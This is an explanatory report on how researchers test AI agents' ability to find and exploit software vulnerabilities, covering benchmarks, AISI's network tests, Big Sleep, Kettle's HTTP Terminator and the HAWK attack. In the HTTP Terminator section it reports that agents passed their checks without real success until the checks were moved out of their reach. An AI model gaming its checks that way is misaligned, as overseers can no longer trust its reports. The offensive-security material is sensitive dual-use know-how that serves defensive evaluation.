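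No combination found every flaw in a single run. One of the applications, a challenge from XBOW's set of 104, has one flag but turned out to contain 20 flaws. An agent could get full marks on the original challenge by finding just one of them, or 5%. The flag was never meant to measure how thoroughly an agent searches, but a company that buys a security test wants to know about every flaw.

Repeated runs helped some agents much more than others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the open-source system Strix made few false reports, and pooling its three runs nearly doubled the share of flaws it found. PentAGI, another system using the same model, also found more flaws over three runs, but it added so many false reports that its combined score for accuracy and coverage fell. A CTF would not have penalised either system for wrong answers.

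Claude Code did best overall, and about 81% of its reports were correct. Three runs are too few to tell apart combinations with similar results. The applications and their known flaws were also public, so a model could have seen some of them in training. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security company, but they tested other developers' systems, not their own.

To avoid public targets, Dahiya and colleagues wrote five new web applications with 118 known flaws. Six leading models of early 2026 each found 4% to 8% of them. With tools to control a browser and to intercept and replay web requests, they found 10% to 19%. Agents of that period scored far higher on CTF sets.

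However, the two percentages measure different things. A CTF score of 80% means the agent found one sufficient flaw in 80% of the challenges, while 8% here means it found 8% of all the flaws. An agent that broke into all five applications through one flaw each would score only about 4% on this measure.

Refusals also lowered some scores. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs, which reflects its safety training rather than its skill. Dahiya and colleagues develop specialised security models, which they ranked above the others, so they had a commercial reason to find the general models weaker. They report that agents following a professional tester's procedure detected over half of the flaws in each class. If that holds up, much of what the general models lacked was a search method, which a better scaffold could supply.

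### Tests built from real flaws

Researchers can also make set tasks more realistic by using flaws that people have found in working software. The tests then differ in how much of the discovery the agent still has to do:

| Test | What the agent receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | The code and a description of the flaw, which may name the faulty function | An input that triggers the flaw |
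| SEC-bench Pro | The code, where to look, the type of flaw and the type of crash to expect | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitGym | An input that already triggers the flaw | A working exploit |

Of these, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most searching to the agent. It contains 344 flaws in very large programs: 103 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's) and 137 in the Linux kernel. Each agent had 90 minutes per flaw and could not use fuzzers, so that success would depend on understanding the code.

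The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, triggered 201 of the 344 flaws (58%). Its success rate was 77% on the Linux kernel and below 50% on both JavaScript engines. Agents send commands to the kernel directly, but they can reach many flaws in a JavaScript engine only by putting the engine into a particular internal state. A test that used only one kind of program would therefore misrepresent the agent's overall ability.

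The time limit also had a large effect. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 tasks, so it solved only 31% of all the tasks but 73% of those it finished. The 73% figure exaggerates its ability, since the tasks it finished were probably the easier ones. But a search of real software can last for weeks, so 90-minute tasks could rank a slow but thorough agent too low.

The rule for counting successes mattered even more for some agents. If any crash had counted, GPT-5.5 would have led Opus 4.6 by 58 to 42 on V8. When Lee and colleagues counted only crashes from the intended flaw, the lead was 49 to 23. CyberGym uses a stricter rule, under which the input must crash the program before the official fix but not after it. That rule would have rejected 204 of the 464 genuine successes across all agents here, in some cases because the fixed program still had a closely related flaw.

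Like BountyBench, these tests usually give no credit to an agent that finds a real flaw other than the one set, even though finding such flaws is the goal of a search for unknown bugs. SEC-bench Pro's evaluation led to the discovery of two unknown flaws in V8, one of which allowed an escape from a protective sandbox and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. Some of the skills must therefore overlap, but two finds are too few to show whether the agents with the best scores are also the best at finding new flaws.

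ExploitGym gives an agent a flaw that somebody has already found, along with a way to trigger it, and tests whether the agent can turn it into a working exploit. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for the newer model. An agent could improve a great deal on this test without getting better at finding flaws.

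OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a related test, ExploitBench. According to noze, the model scored 39.0% on a version that uses flaws from the previous three months. Whether contamination or harder flaws caused the drop, the perfect score was a poor guide to the model's performance on new flaws, even ones people had already found.

### Planted and natural flaws in the same code

A contest can combine the two kinds of measurement by planting flaws in real programs, which already have flaws of their own. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and 18 that nobody had planted.

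The 77% almost certainly does not apply to the natural flaws. If it did, the programs would have contained only about 23 natural flaws in roughly 54 million lines of code. People have since found 46 vulnerabilities in a single version of curl, which has fewer than 200,000 lines. The comparison is rough because the contest accepted only flaws that made a program fail in a way a checker could detect, but it suggests that planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones.

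A contest like this could also provide the missing predictive test. Every system searched the same code under the same rules, so researchers could check whether the systems that found the most planted flaws also found the most natural ones. The combined totals don't show this, and with only seven systems and 18 natural flaws, even a perfect match in the rankings would be modest evidence.

### A network with no planted way in

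AISI tests models on separate challenges and whole simulated networks. On its expert CTF tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news. On an early network called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two according to gentic.news and three according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The two models performed similarly on both tests, but two models with ten network attempts each are too small a sample to show much more.

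The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended company network with a planned route for the attacker. For its hardest network, Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute (AISI) added stronger security and planted no way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI's technical report, says that Zero Energy's builders had analysed the likely threats and reviewed the design for security. An agent could succeed only by finding a route that the builders had missed.

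GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 could come from a true success rate as low as about 74%, but luck can't explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

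This is much better evidence that an agent can discover flaws than a captured flag is. Nobody had guaranteed a solution existed, no write-up could describe one, and the agents had to decide which parts of the network to attack. AISI found that both models did original security research during the test, so they did more than try published exploits.

The test conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what they would do for an ordinary user. A setup mistake also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. This weakens the result more than the missing safeguards do, because gaining initial access is often a large part of an attack, and the successes don't show how often the agents would have managed it without the mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same safeguards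 policy, so the test still distinguishes between model generations.

AISI's test network, Zero Energy, had no defenders watching it. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the one area where GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding on 52% of challenges compared with 51%, so an alert security team might have stopped some of the runs on Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is consistent with AISI's result, because Zero Energy was more secure than earlier test networks but still had a way in.

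An unplanned route can consist of several ordinary mistakes in how one network is set up, each harmless alone, rather than a new vulnerability in widely used software. Finding such a route takes skill and is what many attackers need to do, but an agent that is good at it could still be poor at finding the kind of flaw that curl's maintainers would confirm. AISI ran every attempt on the only network of this kind it has, so the 12 successes are better evidence of how reliably the agent beats Zero Energy than of how many other networks it could break into.

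## Can agents find kinds of vulnerability that nobody had described?

A confirmed zero-day shows that an agent found a flaw its maintainers didn't know about, but the flaw may still be of a very familiar kind. A find can be new to five different degrees, shown here with the invoice site:

| Degree of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| Known bug found again | The agent reports the missing invoice check a week after someone else did |
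| Variant of a patched bug | The site has fixed the check for invoices, and the agent finds the same check missing for receipts |
| New instance of a known class | The agent finds a missing ownership check in another company's software, with no past bug to work from |
| New combination of known flaws | Invoice numbers are too long to guess, but the agent finds another flaw that reveals them and uses the two together |
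| New class or technique | Nobody has yet described missing ownership checks, and the agent realises that many sites will have them |

Everything below the top row can be a zero-day. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes AISLE's account of 12 zero-days that its system found. AISLE also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 identifiers. This is strong evidence that its system finds bugs people have missed, but it does not show whether any of them belonged to a new class.

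The degrees of novelty differ in how much a model could have learned from its training data. The model may have seen both the mistake behind a variant and its approximate location, but it has no description of a new class to learn from. The degrees do not measure difficulty, since another memory error in code that experts have tested for decades may take more skill to find than a new kind of weakness in a product nobody has studied.

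### Big Sleep: searching for variants

Google built its agent Big Sleep partly to look for variants of patched bugs. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, had seen attackers repeatedly exploit such variants. The team also thought the task suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search. The agent starts from a past bug and the theory that a similar one probably exists nearby, so it doesn't have to decide what to look for.

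For the first large trial, the team collected recent changes to the database software SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, each change and its description and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. It found a memory error that an attacker could probably have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed the error the same day, before it reached an official release.

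The bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. While testing a vague suspicion, the agent triggered a slightly different bug, and it explained the cause clearly only after the program crashed. The team notes that human researchers often make discoveries in the same way. The search for variants found a new instance of a known class of bug, since writing outside a reserved block of memory is a very old kind of mistake.

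The discovery also depended on a gap in earlier testing, because SQLite's usual fuzzing set-ups either left out the code that contained the bug or used an older version of that code. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right code for 150 CPU-hours, and it still missed the bug. Even so, they thought a fuzzer written for a specific program would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as the agent.

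Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) says that by August 2025 Big Sleep had reported 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the video library FFmpeg. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* reports that Big Sleep also found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. The SQLite find was evidently not a fluke. But finding more vulnerabilities is not evidence of a new class unless somebody examines what kind of mistake each one was.

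### HTTP Terminator: inventing techniques at scale

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, August 2026) describes an experiment aimed at finding new attack techniques. It used the HTTP Terminator, an automated system that proposes techniques and tries them on live websites. James Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which sells tools for testing websites.

Kettle chose HTTP desync attacks as the topic. On many large sites, a front-end server passes visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins, an attacker can interfere with other visitors' requests. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) explains that Kettle had studied these attacks for four years, so he would know if the system presented a published technique as its own invention.

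In the ideation stage, the system split 138 technical specifications for the web and email into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. It gave a language model one fragment at a time and asked for one to five unusual requests that might confuse a server. Removing duplicates left 30,000 ideas.

The system then tested the ideas on 30,000 websites whose bounty or disclosure programmes allowed it. After sending an unusual request, it sent an ordinary one separately and checked whether the reply had changed. If it had, an agent tried to prove that an attacker could do real harm. In the last stage, which Kettle calls the cascade, each discovery became the starting point for further ideas.

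The tests found about 700 vulnerable targets. This is not a count of how many of the 30,000 ideas worked, because a single idea exposed more than 200 websites. Kettle gives a clearer success rate for a side project, in which the agent proposed and tested 16 ways to make one type of desync attack more reliable, and one worked.

The testing method matters as much as the ideas. XBOW's validators could confirm only classes of vulnerability that someone had written a check for. Kettle's test required only that one request affect the reply to another, so it could detect a form of interference that nobody had described. It could not detect anything else. For example, the system caused some servers to leak the contents of their memory, but did not detect these leaks until Kettle added a detector for unusual replies.

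Kettle calls the models' understanding of the exploitation stage "terrible", because they repeatedly mistook normal server behaviour for a vulnerability. They also stopped when he removed a feature that they wrongly treated as necessary, so he supplied a fake version that did nothing. The agents found ways to pass the checks without a real success, so he moved the final decision into ordinary code that they could not change. He reports that the system produced no false positives after that. Its inventiveness therefore came from combining a model that was often wrong with strict tests that were easy to run.

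### What did the system discover by itself?

The system and its builder contributed different amounts to each discovery:

| Discovery | What the system did | What Kettle did |
|---|---|---|
| Many new ways to trigger a desync | Proposed and tested them | Chose the topic and designed the tests |
| One new desync pattern | Proposed it and later proved it on a bank's servers | Fixed a fault in the test software that had blocked it |
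| One technique for more reliable attacks | Proposed 16 ideas and found the one that worked | Started the side project |
| A zero-day in Apache Traffic Server | Sent the request that exposed it | Had just changed the detector that noticed it |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Suggested the general idea | Recognised its importance and validated it |

Kettle credits the system with inventing and proving the discoveries in the top three rows autonomously, which is generous for the new pattern. The model had proposed it months earlier, but a fault in the test software spoiled every request of that kind. Kettle investigated a strange reply from one of Meta's servers, and two colleagues then used the same idea to exploit another company's login server. He found the fault only after that, when he asked why his own system had missed the login server. Without him, the idea might have stayed unused, and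 the system would have appeared less capable than it was.

The Apache Traffic Server discovery also depended on luck. The model strayed from its instructions and proposed a different type of attack. The system then altered that attack at random, and the altered version happened to work as a desync.

Kettle tried to automate the cascade too. He gave the model the evidence for each discovery and asked what could explain it and whether the explanation had wider consequences. When the answers were too cautious, he replied, "You're not thinking big enough". The model made small connections but struggled with broader ones that he could see. The system tested new desync ideas automatically, but this led to only a few small finds. It passed other ideas to Kettle for review, and one of them became Shared-Parser Confusion.

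A web server that passes messages between visitors and other servers has to read both requests and responses. To save work, developers may use the same parser for both. The parser can then process a request using a rule meant only for responses. Visitors control the requests they send, so an attacker may be able to reach features that the developers thought only another server could use. The model sometimes inferred this general risk from the discovery that servers had misapplied one such rule.

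Kettle counts this as a new class because it describes a design mistake that different products share and has consequences well beyond desync attacks. It also explained odd behaviour he had seen before. The closest earlier work he found was a technique by the researcher Orange Tsai against the Apache web server. The two overlap, but Tsai had not extended the idea to other servers.

This is good evidence that an AI system can contribute to finding a new class, though the claim of novelty rests mainly on one person's judgement of his own project. Few people are better qualified to make that judgement, and he has released the system's source code. His employer, PortSwigger, also benefits, since Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, uses the study to explain the design of its commercial AI testing product. Tsai's work may have been in the model's training data and may have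 supplied part of the idea. Someone who defines classes more broadly could also put Shared-Parser Confusion in an existing class for software that misreads its input.

The evidence that an agent can find a new class of vulnerability without an expert is weaker, because Kettle says that neither he nor the system would have discovered this one alone. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) describes a similar division of work at elttam, where a team found six ways to run code in the AI development tool Flowise. The models were more useful for exploring alternatives after a person had picked a promising direction than for finding subtle bugs on their own.

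### Can context make a model less inventive?

Kettle used short fragments because of an earlier experiment. He had once invented a method for detecting whether a front-end server changes requests before passing them on. The method uses the back-end server's length limit as a ruler, because a request that reaches the limit early must have grown on the way. He had never published it, so no model could have learned it from him. He then tested how often models would invent it themselves:

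| Question | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| General question about detecting such changes | Best OpenAI and Anthropic models at the time | 0% |
| Narrower question that ruled out one common answer | Same | 5% |
| Question with a related technique as inspiration | Same | 0% |
| Question with the same inspiration, asked later | Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The inspiration was a single sentence about an older technique, which Kettle had adapted to invent the ruler. The older technique also uses a length limit, but it measures how long a server takes to reply. The models focused on timing and missed the more general idea of using a limit to measure something.

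Kettle does not give the number of attempts, so the drop from 5% to 0% could be due to chance. If the true rate stayed at 5%, 20 attempts would all fail about 36% of the time, and 100 attempts less than 1% of the time. He also says the inspiration now improves the newer models' results but gives no rate for those models without it, so the rise to 30% may come mostly from better models.

Adding one sentence was enough to distract the models in the experiment, so the problem was what the sentence described, not how much they had to read. This supports a narrower claim than PentesterLab's conclusion that more context can make a model less creative. The HTTP Terminator, by contrast, worked better with added context. Without fragments from specifications, its ideas were rarely new, and many looked copied from Kettle's own papers. The fragments gave the model an unusual starting point without showing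 it an attack to imitate.

Describing a known attack to a model probably makes it more likely to try similar attacks. This helps when the flaw is similar, as in BountyBench, where naming the bug class nearly doubled the value of the flaws agents detected. It can hurt when the solution requires a different idea.

Even a 5% success rate can be useful if answers take little effort to test. Asking the question 59 times would give about a 95% chance of at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95), but someone would still have to pick it out from dozens of wrong ones. The HTTP Terminator could pick out the correct ones for desync attacks because websites' replies showed which ideas worked. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose topics where automatic testing is extremely difficult.

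### HAWK: a new attack from known mathematics

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so recipients can check who sent them. A team that included researchers from Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI had designed HAWK to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

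Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher worked with a group of agents running the model. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures HAWK relies on. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas.

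The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether this could be done for HAWK. The agents found one that, for a small version called HAWK-256, cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but remove much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

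The attack on HAWK was a new combination of known ideas. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. That is still a considerable achievement, because HAWK's expert reviewers had the same tools.

The agents also nearly missed the attack. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent working on the same idea made it succeed. In a separate project, Claude at first made no serious attempt to improve attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, because it considered this impossible. After a researcher repeatedly told it to look for difficult and original results, it found a faster attack on a weakened version of the cipher. Kettle similarly complained that the model was not thinking big enough. In both cases, people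 helped more by pushing the model to be ambitious than by providing technical insight, so a test that prompts a model only once, in neutral words, may underestimate what it can invent.

Anthropic distinguishes mathematical flaws in a cryptographic method from mistakes programmers make when they implement it. The HAWK attack exploits a mathematical flaw, and the search for it differed from a search for software flaws. A person chose the target, a public document specified it completely, and earlier research had identified the property to look for. Anyone can also check the attack by running it on a small version of HAWK. By contrast, perhaps nobody has written down the rules the invoice site is supposed to enforce.

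HAWK therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can recognise new classes of software flaw. It is evidence against the view that models can only repeat attacks from their training data, because this attack was new. Finding software flaws also takes some of the same skills, such as reading earlier research, testing many ideas and noticing where a known tool has not been tried.

Checking results can limit this kind of research more than finding them does. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. For a new class of software flaw, a working exploit may be only partial verification, because it proves that one system is vulnerable but not that the general idea is new or applies elsewhere.

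### Do agents keep to familiar attacks?

An agent that always tries the same few attacks is unlikely to discover a new one. Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *CyBiasBench*, recorded five agents in 630 sessions against three web applications. In 180 sessions the agents chose their own approach, and in the other 450 the instructions told them to concentrate on one type of attack. A program sorted the agents' web traffic into ten known types. The free-choice sessions gave these averages:

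| Agent | Most-used type | Types tried per session | Share of attempts on the session's main type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Information disclosure | 7.8 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | Authentication bypass | 7.7 | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Kimi k2.5 | SQL injection | 7.2 | 34.5% | 25.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Information disclosure | 4.1 | 50.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL injection | 3.1 | 66.6% | 31.7% |

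Codex and Gemini each concentrated on a narrow subset of attacks. Lim and colleagues conclude that all five agents did, but the other three tried more than seven of the ten types in an average session. All five had stable preferences, which varied less with the wording of the instructions than between agents. A program could identify the agent from its pattern of attacks alone 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

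The agents also resisted changing their habits. When told to concentrate on one type, they followed the instruction more closely if they already favoured that type (a rank correlation of 0.53). Every agent's average success rate fell under such instructions, by between 0.8 and 13.6 percentage points. Part of this fall may be unrelated to habits, because only some of the ten types could work on MLflow, one of the three applications, and an agent that followed instructions to try the others there would fail.

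Narrow habits did not always lead to worse results. Gemini tried the fewest types but succeeded almost as often as Claude, which tried the most. Milner and colleagues add that an agent with strong preferences can still solve a challenge honestly.

CyBiasBench cannot show whether agents look for undescribed attacks. It put traffic that fitted none of its ten attack types into an "others" category, then left that category out of these measures because it might be ordinary browsing. A new type of attack could have ended up there. The study also had no human testers, so it does not show that agents try a narrower range of attacks than people do. The models it tested are now several generations old.

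HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that organisations relying on the same few models will share the same blind spots, which capable attackers will look for. In her view, running one model a hundred times gives variations of one kind, while thousands of independent researchers start from ideas that no model shares. Her company's business gives her a commercial reason to favour human hackers.

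Sprague points out that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. Demand for their work grew, but most of them use AI too, so their income does not measure what people find without it. Chrome's bounty programme is slightly better evidence of that. According to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, the programme now asks outsiders for findings that add to what Google's internal AI tools catch. Google evidently expects those tools to miss some flaws, although outsiders could use a different AI tool to find them.

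The differences between agents in CyBiasBench suggest that using several models would reduce the problem. Some of it could remain, because the models may all have learned from much the same public writing about security. If that writing does not describe a class of vulnerability, every model could miss it, even if they tend to choose different attacks.

### How often do people find new classes?

People rarely discover new classes either. The 40 real flaws in BountyBench all fell into 27 existing classes. With a sample this small, the true share of flaws that belong to a new class could still be as high as about 7%. The sample may also understate that share, because people who catalogue flaws tend to put each one in the nearest existing class.

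Looking for familiar mistakes is often sensible. Project Zero considers the manual search for variants of known vulnerabilities cost-effective for attackers, and a bounty hunter who needs an income has little reason to spend months on an idea that may never work. Important new techniques also seem to be rare. PortSwigger runs an annual selection of the ten best new web hacking techniques. More than ten appear each year, but a top ten would make little sense if an ordinary week of bounty hunting produced several important ones.

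When people find a new class of vulnerability, it can be worth a lot. Kettle's *HTTP/1.1 must die* introduced several new classes of desync attack in 2025, which he used to find flaws that had exposed tens of millions of websites. PortSwigger's *How to join the desync endgame* counts two new classes and reports that Kettle and his collaborators earned more than $350,000 in payouts from the work. Even experts usually build on older ideas. Kettle, for example, says only that he "repopularized" desync attacks in 2019.

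If an agent has not found a new class of vulnerability, that is only weak evidence that it cannot. Suppose that one in every 1,000 valid reports by people describes a new class. XBOW had 433 accepted reports in 2025. If its agent found new classes at the same rate as people, the chance that none of those reports described one would be 0.999⁴³³, or about 65%. The rate is invented, but any low rate leads to a similar result. It would take a very long time to learn from real bug reports alone whether agents are worse than people at finding new classes.

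Most set tasks also cannot show whether agents can find new kinds of vulnerability, because their designers build them from classes that already have names. The 118 flaws in the test by Dahiya and colleagues, for example, come from more than 20 families in the CWE catalogue. An agent that found them all would show that it can recognise known classes in unfamiliar applications.

### A test with unfamiliar classes

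Researchers could test whether agents can find new kinds of vulnerability by using techniques that became public only after a model's training cutoff. They would compare the agent's results on tasks built around these techniques with its results on equally difficult tasks built around techniques the model had probably seen. The agent would have no internet access. People who had not read about the new techniques would attempt the same tasks, to show how much harder an unfamiliar technique is for anyone.

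Invented results show why the people are necessary:

| | Familiar techniques | New techniques | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| People | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The agent's success rate falls by 30 points, but people's falls by 15 on the same tasks. The part that suggests a particular weakness of the agent is the difference:

extra fall = (80 − 50) − (60 − 45) = 15 points

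If each group had 100 tasks, and the agent and a person each attempted every task once, the 95% margin on this result would be about 19 points either way, assuming independent outcomes. The true difference could be zero. Three hundred tasks in each group would reduce the margin to about 11 points. However, important new techniques are rare, so researchers might have to build all 300 new tasks from perhaps ten of them. An agent that grasps one technique may solve all 30 tasks based on it, so those tasks give much less information than 30 tasks based on different techniques.

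Matching the tasks for difficulty would be the hardest part, because a task may be easy for somebody who already knows the technique, even if the technique took years to discover. The researchers could match tasks by how long people take to carry out each attack after reading an explanation of it. The flaws would then be about equally hard to exploit, and the tasks would differ mainly in how hard it is to think of the attack.

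The test would also need tasks that do not reveal the answer. A strange feature is easy to spot on a small artificial server, but on a real server it would be hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. An agent might break in through a familiar flaw that the task's designers had overlooked, so researchers would have to read the logs to check which technique it used.

A technique's publication date can also be misleading. Parts of the idea may have appeared earlier, as Tsai's work did before Shared-Parser Confusion, and developers sometimes continue to train a model after its stated cutoff. Researchers now also use AI to find new techniques. If a model helped to discover most of the techniques in a test, the test would favour techniques that models can find over those they tend to miss.

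No published study appears to have run this test in full. Lee and colleagues compared old CTF challenges with live ones, but a new challenge usually contains a known class of flaw. Kettle's experiment with the length-limit ruler comes closest, because he had not yet published the technique and so knew that the models could not have memorised it from his work. But the experiment covered only one technique, and the models had to suggest a method, not use it. It also had no matching familiar task and no human group. Kettle improved the success rate by wording the question to rule out a common answer, which was easier because he knew the answer he wanted. He has now published the technique, so models trained from now on may remember it.
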